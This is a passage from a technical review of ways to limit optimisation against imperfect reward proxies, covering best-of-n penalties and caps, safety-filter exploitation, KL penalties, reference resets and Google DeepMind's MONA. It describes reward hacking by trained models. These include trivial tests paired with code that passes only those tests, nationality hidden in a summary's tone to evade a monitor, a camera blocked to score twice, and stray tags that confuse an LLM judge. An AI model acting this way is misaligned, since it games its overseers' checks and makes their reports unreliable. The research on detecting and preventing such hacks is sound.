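Khalaf and colleagues first took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and built a proxy that was correct except among its highest-scoring responses, where higher scores meant lower quality. Even when this reversal affected only the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50 onwards. A second experiment used 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. Its proxies were small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. Where quality rose and then fell, tuning recovered the peak. For some proxies that disagreed with the gold model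 throughout, the best setting was not to select at all.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

A developer can lower the proxy's scores for unusual answers that a larger search finds, instead of limiting n. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) start from the idea that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike its training data. They train a second, smaller network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. This network predicts poorly on unusual answers, so they subtract a multiple of its error from the reward and select the answer with the highest resulting score.

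They tested this with a 3-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 candidates per question. The true goal was a correct final answer. They trained the second network only on questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but also tested it on two harder sets. Each cell below gives the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Reward model with penalty |
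|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 81.3%, 80.3% | 82.6%, 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 12.3%, 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 22.9%, 22.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |

Yu and colleagues describe accuracy on GSM8K as improving with every increase in n, but their figures show a slight fall from the peak. The penalty still removed most of the decline. On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar answer worked best, so using the reward model made selection worse there.

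Part of the penalty's benefit may come from formatting. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the answer that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty moved it down to 996th place. A penalty on unfamiliarity would also count against a correct answer that was original. An earlier method by Audrey Huang and colleagues keeps the whole distribution of selected answers close to the base. Yu and colleagues report that this method also prevents the decline, but does not easily beat ordinary best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

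### Capping the score

A developer can also cap the reward itself. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this on a method that guides a model while it writes. At each step, the method considers the most likely next tokens (words or parts of words). It multiplies each token's reward by a strength setting, adds the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total.

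They used a model with 8 billion parameters and guidance strengths from 0.5 to 2. GPT-4 compared the guided answers with the same model's unguided answers on 300 prompts. Without a cap, higher strengths raised the reward, but the share of guided answers that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the unguided ones dropped below 40%. Capping each token's reward at 5 or 2 lowered the reward and improved GPT-4's ratings at the higher strengths. With the cap at 2, they found no reward hacking at any strength they tried.

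The cap works because it limits how far the reward can shift the choice away from the model's most likely token. If rewards lie between 0 and 2 and the strength is 1, the reward can replace that token only with one that is at least 1/e², or about 1/7, as likely under the model. At a strength of 2, the limit falls to about 1/55. These limits apply to each token, so small departures can still add up over a long answer.

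The drawback of a plain cap is that every option above it gets the same score. On another set of prompts, a cap slightly raised the average reward of this method, from 3.26 to 3.29, but lowered that of a related method from 3.10 to 2.96. Wang, Lin and colleagues did better with a threshold calculated separately for each prompt. Answers well above the threshold get nearly the full reward, and those well below it get almost none. This raised the averages to 3.40 and 3.37.

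They did not test caps on best-of-n, but capping the score there would produce something very like a quantilizer. Suppose the cap equals the score that only 1% of base outputs reach, and the software breaks ties at random. When n is large, several candidates will usually reach the cap, and picking one at random amounts to a random draw from the top 1% of base outputs. Even with a million candidates, no output could then be more than 100 times as likely as it is among base outputs.

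### Safety filters that selection can exploit

Many systems draw n candidates, use a safety model to filter out unsafe ones, and return the remaining candidate with the highest reward. The filter misses some unsafe outputs, and *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) shows that selecting for reward can favour them. Suppose 1% of all outputs are unsafe, pass the filter and score higher than any safe output can. The system then returns an unsafe output at least 63% of the time with 100 candidates and 99% of the time with 500.

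In a toy simulation, 39% of candidates were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The reward model's errors were five times as spread out for unsafe candidates as for safe ones. The share of returned outputs that were unsafe rose from 2.3% with one candidate to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the candidates that passed did not produce this rise, so the ranking caused it.

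The effect was much smaller with real models. Wachi and colleagues took 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests and drew 256 responses to each from a 7-billion-parameter model. Llama Guard 3, a safety model from Meta, filtered the responses. A different classifier, which also makes mistakes, judged which responses were actually unsafe.

| Reward model | Unsafe, 1 candidate | Unsafe, 256 candidates | No safe candidate available | Unsafe candidate outranked the safe ones |
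|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |

The last two columns divide the unsafe results at 256 candidates by cause. Both rows used the same responses and filter, so the difference came entirely from the ranking. A larger search made the system less safe with one reward model and safer with the other, and a developer could not have predicted which from the filter's accuracy alone.

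Wachi and colleagues also tested a selection rule that stays close to the distribution of responses that pass the filter. This limits the unsafe share to a level that does not grow with n, but the rule can't identify unsafe responses that the filter has let through. With Skywork and 256 candidates, it returned unsafe responses 8.7% of the time, more often than ordinary selection did.

### Weights, selections and prompts

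Best-of-n leaves the model unchanged, but developers often use the same imperfect score to train the model or revise its standing instructions. Wahi compares the three approaches.

| What optimisation changes | Usual limit | What people can inspect | Particular danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Training effort or a KL penalty | Numbers that are hard to interpret | An exploit that lasts and is hard to trace |
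| The selection among outputs | Number of candidates | The candidates and the choice | Larger searches reach rarer scoring errors |
| The standing prompt | Length or number of edits | The text itself | A short edit can affect every later answer |

In a working system, one prompt revision raised an AI judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt used vocabulary the judge tended to approve, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

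Wahi gives a counterexample to ranking the three approaches by how far they move a model. Three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but a proxy wrongly gives the second a score of 1. One method can shift the probabilities to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, a distance of 0.280 nats. Another can shift them only to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, a distance of 0.013 nats. The second method moves the model about a twentieth as far, but it is the only one that makes the overrated output more common.

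KL divergence limits how much the proxy's average error can change. If the errors lie within a range of width w, the change is at most w × √(KL/2). This bound is 0.56w for best-of-4 and 1.26w for best-of-64. The bound for best-of-64 is not useful, because the average can never change by more than w.

Wahi also uses an example with five outputs and two proxies to show that restricting the optimisation method protects against proxy errors far from the starting behaviour, but not against those close to it. The first proxy overrates rare outputs. With this proxy, best-of-n raises true quality from 0.31 to a peak of 0.68 before it falls towards 0.10. A more restricted method, standing in for prompt revision, ends at 0.60 because it cannot concentrate on the rarest output. The second proxy overrates the most common output, and the restricted method then lowers true quality to 0.04.

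Real systems often combine prompt revision, selection and training on the selected outputs. A revised prompt can make an exploit more common, selection can then amplify it, and training can make it permanent. The limit for best-of-n covers only the selection step, and KL divergences do not simply add up across steps. Wahi therefore recommends testing the combined system even if every part has passed its own tests.

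### Choosing n when nobody measures the true goal

HedgeTune needs true scores, and the rule from Aouad and colleagues needs a value of p that nobody knows. But a developer can ask people to judge a limited number of outputs, and the choice of outputs makes a large difference.

Suppose people read 3,000 single draws and find no serious failures. They can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1 draw in 1,000 is a serious failure, so best-of-64 would return one at most 6.4% of the time. They could support almost the same figure by reading 47 outputs selected by best-of-64 and finding no serious failures. This takes far less human effort but more computing, and it works only for failures that the readers can recognise, on prompts like the ones they tested.

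Reusing one pool of judged responses for many values of n is less reliable when n is a large fraction of the pool. In a pool of 1,000 responses to a prompt, best-of-500 returns the top-scoring response half the time, so the estimate for n = 500 depends heavily on the judgement of that one response. The developer needs a pool much larger than n, or a great many prompts.

A second reward model can provide a cheaper warning. Wang, Lin and colleagues had reward models rank ten responses to each of 300 prompts. One pair ranked the same response first for 19.7% of the prompts and another pair for 35.7%, when chance alone would give 10%. A developer could therefore select with one model, score the results with another, and stop raising n when the second score stops improving. But two reward models may share a weakness, such as a preference for long answers, and then both scores would keep rising.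 If the developer keeps adjusting the system to raise the second model's score, that model becomes part of the proxy, so the developer should hold back some human judgements until the end.

Without good evidence of any of these kinds, there is a case for keeping n small. Under the limit that Aouad and colleagues proved, selection with even a perfect proxy could improve average quality by at most 1.1 standard deviations with n = 4, 2.5 with n = 64 and 3.4 with n = 1,024. Raising n from 64 to 1,024 therefore increases the maximum possible gain by about a third, but multiplies the maximum possible hidden harm by 16.

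## KL penalties: keeping a trained model close to its starting point

A cap on n limits the search around a finished model. When developers train a model on a proxy instead, they usually limit optimisation with a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the model moves away from the starting model. The idea comes from control theory. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Ziegler and colleagues with bringing it to language models in 2019.

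### The objective and its optimum

Let π₀ be the starting model, usually one that already follows instructions, and let r(y) be the proxy reward for an output y. Training looks for the model π that maximises

average of r(y) under π − β × KL(π ‖ π₀).

The number β is the price of moving one nat, in units of reward. If β is zero, the objective takes no account of the starting model. For any larger β, the best possible model is

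π(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one output's reward is higher than another's by β, training multiplies the odds between them by e, or about 2.7. An output that the starting model would never produce keeps a probability of zero. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, the starting model carries fluency and a sense of what a reasonable response looks like, and the penalty helps to preserve them.

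The earlier example with three outputs, in which C is the rare hack with the highest score, shows what β does.

| β | Chance of A (good) | Chance of B (mediocre) | Chance of C (hack) | Distance moved | Expected true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 45% | 2% | 0.00 nats | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.20 nats | 0.82 |
| 0.04 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.55 nats | 0.86 |
| 0.02 | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0.70 nats | 0.85 |
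| 0.01 | 77% | 0% | 23% | 0.91 nats | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 31% | 0% | 69% | 2.30 nats | 0.55 |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% | 3.90 nats | 0.40 |

If all rewards lie within a range of width w, the formula implies that no output can become more than e^(w/β) times as likely as it was in the starting model. This limit resembles the quantilizer's guarantee, but it weakens exponentially as β falls. In the example, w is 0.16, so the factor is at most 55 when β is 0.04 and about 9 million when β is 0.01. If the reward has no upper limit, the formula gives no such guarantee.

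### When errors have heavy tails

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) asked in *Catastrophic Goodhart* whether a KL penalty can make up for errors in the reward. The proxy reward is again the true goal G plus an error ξ, and the answer depends on the tails of the distribution of ξ.

The favourable case has light tails and an error independent of the goal. Since e^((G+ξ)/β) is the product of e^(G/β) and e^(ξ/β), training then raises the goal as much as it would with a perfect proxy at the same β. The error only makes the model move further than necessary. Suppose the goal and the error both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The average goal rises by 1 and the model moves 1 nat when β = 1, and the average goal rises by 2 and the model moves 4 nats when β = 0.5. If the goal has no upper limit, loosening the penalty can raise its average as high as the developer likes.

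When errors in the proxy reward are heavy-tailed, a model can earn a huge proxy reward while staying very close to its starting point. If the reward under the starting model exceeds any large number t with probability 1/t², outputs with rewards above t have an average reward of 2t. The model can raise its average reward by making those outputs more common, without otherwise changing the relative probabilities of outputs.

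| Threshold t | Chance of exceeding t at the start | New chance | Gain in average reward | Distance moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | About 20 | 0.01 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | About 20 | 0.00015 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 1,000 | About 2,000 | 0.02 nats |

In the top row, the gain is 0.001 × 20,000 = 20. The distance is about 0.001 × ln(100,000), or 0.0115 nats, less a small correction because every other output becomes slightly rarer. Going further out into the tail gives the same gain for less distance, because the new chance can shrink in proportion to 1/t while the logarithm grows only slowly. With a light-tailed reward that exceeds t with probability e^(−t), even the smallest shift that adds 20 to the average would move the model 17 nats.

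Kwa and colleagues prove that, for every heavy-tailed reward with a finite average, some model can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model in KL divergence. If the true goal has light tails, such a small change can barely affect its average, so the model gains almost nothing that people want. They call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. Raising β does not remove the problem, because the reward minus the penalty can still be arbitrarily high for any β.

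The theorem shows that such models exist, but training may not find them, because reinforcement learning strengthens only the outputs it samples. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), learned from 512 outputs at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5 million in all. A run of that size would have about a 5% chance of sampling, even once, an output whose probability stayed at 1 in 100 million. This protection is only partial, because training can also approach a rare output gradually, through similar outputs that earn slightly more reward than average. Kwa and colleagues themselves think it more likely that reward and distance would both keep growing.

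They also measured how two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and Starling 7B-alpha, score text. Pythia's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked roughly like a bell curve, as did Starling's for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. An automated search found sequences that Starling scored highly, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write them. If it wrote the best one 1% of the time, its KL divergence from its starting point would be about 13 nats and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

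This is mildly reassuring about reward models of that kind, but the search could cover only a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2,000 possible sequences. Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and the favourable theorem also requires the errors to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues consider independence unlikely. They note that Gao and colleagues' experiments found over-optimisation, which should not happen with light-tailed, independent errors.

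An example in the paper shows why independence matters. The true goal follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error averages zero at every level of the goal, but it has a standard deviation of 2 when the goal is between −1 and 1 and is always zero elsewhere. A very high score is then most likely to come from a mediocre output with a large error. Strong selection therefore raises the goal only to 1, although both tails are light and an accurate proxy would have raised it without limit. The paper gives the limit as 0, but the best of the mediocre outputs still have an advantage.

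A developer can rule out the catastrophic case by capping the reward. But if the extreme scores are real rather than mistakes, the cap introduces a new error, as it would for a trading program whose occasional huge gains and losses matter most.

### Staying close to an imitator

A KL penalty keeps a model close to its starting point, π₀, which is only an imitation of people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to this imitation may do little to keep a capable agent close to human behaviour.

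KL divergence differs from ordinary distance because two policies can both be close to a third without being close to each other. Suppose people never take some action, but an imitator trained on limited data gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of 0 nats from it, and the people have a divergence of only 0.001 nats from it. But the agent's divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes takes the action they never take.

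The main theorem turns this into a strategy for the agent. It assumes an ideal imitator, which considers every computable explanation of the behaviour it has seen and gives more weight to shorter ones.

1. Take any explanation that fits the data so far. Add the rule "after event E, pursue the highest reward", where E has never happened.
2. The new explanation fits the past equally well, so the data cannot count against it.
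3. If the rule takes k bits to write, the new explanation has at least 2^(−k) times the weight of the original one.
4. When E happens, the agent can therefore pursue the reward at a total cost of no more than about k × ln 2 nats, however long it then continues.

A rule that takes 100 bits to describe would add at most 69 nats of KL divergence over the agent's whole life. More training data helps only by making it harder to find a simple event that has never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this difficulty grows extraordinarily slowly.

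They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. The researchers first tried an ordinary KL penalty but could not find a workable strength, because the penalty either had no effect on the agent or kept it from learning anything. They then set a hard limit on the KL divergence of 10 or 20 nats per 256-token conversation.

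At a KL divergence of 20 nats, the agents learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored each silent reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Most of the divergence came from the first few empty lines. After those, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so staying silent added almost nothing to the divergence. The 10-nat agents partly learned the same behaviour. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the 10-nat agents 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agents 89% of the time.

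If an agent within 10 nats of its base model always behaves a certain way, the base model must behave that way at least once in 22,000 attempts. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers with silence, so the agent's behaviour had probably diverged further from people's than from Mixtral's. They recommend limiting the total divergence over a whole conversation instead of the average per token, because the average can stay low when a switch to abnormal behaviour adds a lot of divergence but the long stretch that follows adds little.

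The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer could run, and the failure in the experiment, silence, is harmless. But the experiment supports the part of the argument that matters most in practice, that a simple departure from normal behaviour can incur only a small KL penalty. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) makes a similar point about reasoning models that are rewarded for agreeing with the majority of their own answers. The penalty adds up over tokens, so changing a few answer tokens adds much less to it than changing the reasoning before them. Training can therefore push the model towards giving the same answer every time without improving its reasoning.

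As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible explanations of human behaviour and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person for help. If the true explanation is in the set, any agent is at least as close to the people being imitated as it is to the imitator. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version.

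### Penalising the states an agent reaches

For an agent that acts many times, the usual penalty can also miss large changes in outcomes. It compares the actions that two policies would choose in the same situation, but small differences in action can lead to very different situations. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of a program that doses insulin for a simulated diabetic patient. Its proxy reward puts too much weight on the price of insulin. A program that gives slightly less insulin than normal at every step looks close to its starting policy, yet the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

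They therefore compare how often each policy visits each state and takes each action there, much as Kosoy's version of quantilizing does. They also replace KL with the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the average ratio of new to old frequency under the new policy, minus 1. KL averages the logarithm of that ratio, so it rises much less when the new policy favours outcomes that were extremely rare under the old one. In the heavy-tailed example, a gain of 20 takes a KL divergence of only 0.01 or 0.00015 nats, but the χ² divergence is about 100 in both cases.

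If ρ is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the starting policy, they prove that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)),

where each gain is in standard deviations of that reward under the starting policy. Suppose ρ is 0.9 and the proxy has risen by 1 standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the true reward has risen by at least 0.63. If χ² is 4, the guarantee shrinks to 0.14, and if χ² is 9, there is none. A developer needs some measurements of the true reward to estimate ρ, but only for ordinary behaviour.

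Laidlaw and colleagues tested several penalties in five settings. Each figure below is the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Task | Starting policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
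| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a penalty, every agent did worse than its starting policy. The ordinary KL penalty prevented most of the damage, but in insulin dosing and pandemic control it brought little or no improvement over the starting policy. Extending the penalty to states came close to the best achievable score for insulin but not for the pandemic. Policies trained on the true reward, which provide that benchmark, scored −43.4 for insulin and −2.65 for the pandemic.

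These results show each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers chose using the true reward. The state penalty also relies on another learned measure, a neural network that estimates how far the visited states have shifted. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, penalising states and penalising actions are equivalent, so the small gain in the last row comes from using χ². The choice between states and actions will matter more for agents that use tools over many steps.

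### The penalty in recent recipes for reasoning models

Training on human preferences still normally includes a KL penalty, as Wang and colleagues describe. Since early 2025, developers have often weakened or dropped the penalty when training reasoning models, which learn from automatic checks of their answers.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero used a KL penalty with β = 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. DeepSeek explains that a model may have to move far from where it began over thousands of steps, and that updating the reference balances exploration against stability. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used open recipe, removed the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning will diverge from its starting point anyway. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's results, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero,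 Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among the other recipes without the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) adds GLM-4.5 and Olmo, and notes that the Kimi team kept the penalty for stability.

Developers who drop the KL penalty mostly say that it slows learning. Skywork-OR1's developers found that the penalty held their model so close to the reference model that its score on a mathematics competition levelled off. *Kevin* (2025), which trained a model to write programs for graphics processors, saw the reward level off with a penalty weight of β = 0.001 and limited the size of each training update instead. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) argues that the penalty is meant to keep a model where a learned reward model is reliable, so it is unnecessary when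 answers can be checked. Removing the penalty also saves the memory needed to hold the reference model.

Other teams found that they needed the penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without one, but a penalty with a weight of β = 0.0001 prevented this. *APO* (2025) reports that an image-reasoning model learned faster without the penalty, but then began to get worse, and did less well on general tests. The penalty may slow learning partly because of a flaw in how developers apply it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that a common way of adding KL to the training loss pushes the model in a systematically wrong direction. In its tests, unbiased versions always did better.

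Settings this low can steady training, but they do little to discourage hacking. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and the model solves a problem on 1% of attempts. To solve it every time, the model must move ln(100), or 4.6 nats. With β = 0.001 that costs 0.0046, against a gain of 0.99. A hack that the starting model produces once in a billion attempts would cost only 0.02. (Recipes differ in how they scale rewards and count KL, so these figures are rough.)

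Whether this matters depends on how easily a model can fool the check. Ackermann and colleagues trained small models on school mathematics problems, using either a fixed rule or another small language model to judge the answers. The table shows the share of test problems that the models actually solved.

| Judge | Model size (parameters) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
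|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the fixed rule, the KL penalty did not help and held back the smaller model. With the language model as judge, training without a penalty ruined the larger model, and the KL penalty prevented this. In such runs, the researchers saw models add stray brackets and invented tags that confused the judge. The last column shows their own method, which steers training away from places where a small change in the model changes the reward sharply. They did not tune the KL penalty in this experiment, so its figures may understate how well it can work.

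Models can exploit fixed rules too. After its model began to skip its reasoning, the visual-reasoning team rewarded longer output, and the model responded by adding empty tags. DeepSeek was more cautious with rewards from a learned model of preferences, using them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

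### How resets let the total drift grow

Replacing the reference model with the current model resets the measured KL divergence to zero. *FABSVer* (2026), which trains models to solve mathematics problems and check their own work, describes this as releasing the KL budget. *Scaling Up RL* (NVIDIA, 2025) combined a small penalty (β = 0.0001) with occasional resets, typically when test results had fallen or stopped improving. NVIDIA's researchers found that without resets, the penalty would dominate training and stop the model from changing. Over a long series of runs, their small model gained 14.7 percentage points in mathematics and 13.9 in coding, though other changes to the training method also contributed.

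Each reset weakens the limit set by the KL penalty. A stage that runs until it reaches its optimum multiplies an output's probability by e^(r/β), apart from the constant that makes probabilities add up to 1. Ackermann and colleagues prove that after k such stages the factor is e^(k × r/β), the same as for a single stage with a penalty of β/k. Ten resets therefore leave a penalty about a tenth as strong, and the penalty approaches zero as the number of resets grows.

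In the three-output example, suppose a developer trains with β = 0.04 and resets the reference after each stage. The first stage gives the best result in the earlier table, with a 6% chance of the hack. Two stages are equivalent to a single stage with β = 0.02, eight to β = 0.005 and twenty to β = 0.002, at which point the model returns the hack 99.9% of the time. The final model is 3.9 nats from the original, even though the distances moved in the twenty stages add up to less than 1 nat. Each stage after the first moves the model at most 0.04 nats, so a developer who measured only the distance from the current reference would see nothing unusual.

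Real stages usually stop before they reach the optimum, so actual drift may be slower. Resets can also help. Ackermann and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts, with a larger reward model standing in for the true goal. A 1-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the reference summaries 78% of the time with resets and 62% with a fixed reference model. A weaker penalty with a fixed reference model reached a similar proxy reward but a clearly lower true reward. The researchers think long training within each stage settles the model in regions where the reward model is more accurate. On a second task, resets helped the smallest of three models slightly but did worse than a fixed reference model for the other two.

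A developer who uses resets can still keep a copy of the original model and measure the total distance from it at each reset. This would reveal the drift in the three-output example, but it could miss a serious hack as rare as the outputs in the heavy-tailed example.

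## MONA: limiting how far ahead an agent is rewarded for planning

Besides using a KL penalty to limit how far training can move a model, developers can limit how far back a reward reaches. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a high score at the end of a task strengthens every step that led to it, including early steps that only made the score easier to get. *MONA* (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), published in January 2025 by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a way to prevent this. Each step earns its own immediate reward, plus an overseer's judgement of how promising the step looks for the rest of the task, and later results never change what an earlier step earned.

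MONA targets *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high score by combining steps that would not have earned it separately. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and then do something the sensor would have caught. Such a plan may be hard for people to recognise, because each step can look harmless and early steps can undermine the checks on later ones. Farquhar and colleagues try to remove the agent's reason for learning a hack, without assuming that the overseer can spot one.

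### The two training targets

Write sₜ for the situation at step t, aₜ for the agent's action and r for the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

r(sₜ, aₜ) + expected value of [γ × r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² × r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …],

where the sum runs to the end of the task. The *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval, A:

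r(sₜ, aₜ) + A(sₜ, aₜ).

The agent can still learn long plans, because the overseer approves of steps that seem useful for reaching a later goal. But training favours only plans whose value the overseer can recognise in advance. The overseer may be a person, a model trained on people's judgements or a research team, and can take as long as necessary. The only restriction is that approval must not depend on the action's outcome.

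In a Google DeepMind task, an agent writes ten tests for a sorting program and then writes the program. A language model rates the tests for validity and correctness, and the agent earns 0.1 for a perfect rating. Nobody checks whether the tests cover a good range of cases. The agent then earns up to 1 for the share of its own tests that the program passes, minus a small penalty for the program's length. The code rewards below are invented, and γ is 1.

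| Tests the agent writes | Reward for tests | Reward for code | Credit for test-writing, ordinary training | Credit for test-writing, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten varied, correct tests | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| One trivial test, repeated ten times | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The trivial test might use a list that is already sorted, so a program can pass by returning its input unchanged. Ordinary training strengthens the habit of writing such tests because they make the second step easier. MONA gives the agent no reason to prefer either trivial or varied tests, so if the agent writes varied ones, the habit probably comes from its earlier training.

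Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that an ordinary agent choosing an action has an incentive to influence every later state and reward, while a MONA agent's incentive is limited to influencing the current state, reward and approval.

### Three experiments

The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three settings.

| Experiment | Multi-step hack | Proxy reward, ordinary | Proxy reward, MONA | True goal, ordinary | True goal, MONA |
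|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-driven Development | Write trivial tests, then code that passes only those | Higher | Lower | Worse on hidden tests | Better on hidden tests |
| Loan Applications | Hide nationality in a summary, then use it to decide | Close to the maximum of 1 | About 0.4 | Decisions depend on nationality | Decisions do not |
| Camera Dropbox | Block a camera, then score twice | 1.91 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

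For Test-driven Development, the coding task described above, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, on 649 short Python problems, with ten runs per method. The model could already solve most problems of this kind, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. They measured true performance with good tests that the agent never saw, and published the scores as curves without giving averages.

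After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was hacking strongly. Given a sorting problem, it tested the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 ten times and submitted a program that returned the list unchanged. The correct program was eight characters longer, which would have lowered the reward by only 0.016. The MONA agent wrote the correct program. Both agents had tried multi-step hacks during training, so MONA did not succeed merely because its agent never encountered one.

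In Loan Applications, the same model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

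The ordinary agent scored far above that, yet the monitor almost never flagged its behaviour. The agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. Swapping only the nationality sharply lowered its score but barely changed the MONA agent's. Each method had five runs.

The monitor mattered little. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid them in its tone. They suspect that earlier safety training had made the model reluctant to mention nationality openly. Other models may be able to read such a signal. In *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026), which reused the loan task without testing MONA, an untrained model predicted decisions from the tone as accurately as the model trained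 to use it.

Camera Dropbox is a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent should push one box into a hole, and the game ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent can hack the game by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing in both. The proxy reward is 1 for each box, while the true reward is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from Google DeepMind's released data for agents with small neural networks. Ordinary training led to the hack in 91.5% of games and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. The rewards in the table follow from these rates, ignoring a small penalty for each move. For ordinary training, the proxy reward is 2 × 0.915 + 0.077 ≈ 1.91, and the true reward is about 0.08 because a hacked game is worth 1 − 1 = 0.

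MONA also removed the hack from an agent that started out using it every time. This is good evidence that the method changes what training rewards, and doesn't just make the agent less likely to discover the hack.

A fourth experiment was inconclusive. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and the researchers expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various forms of collusion but never settled on one, so there was no stable collusion for MONA to prevent.

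The three successful tests show that MONA can prevent hacks that researchers deliberately made easy to learn and observe. Two of the tests involve only two steps. In Camera Dropbox, approval came from a policy that was already optimal for the true reward, which no overseer of a difficult real task would have.

### Where the approval comes from

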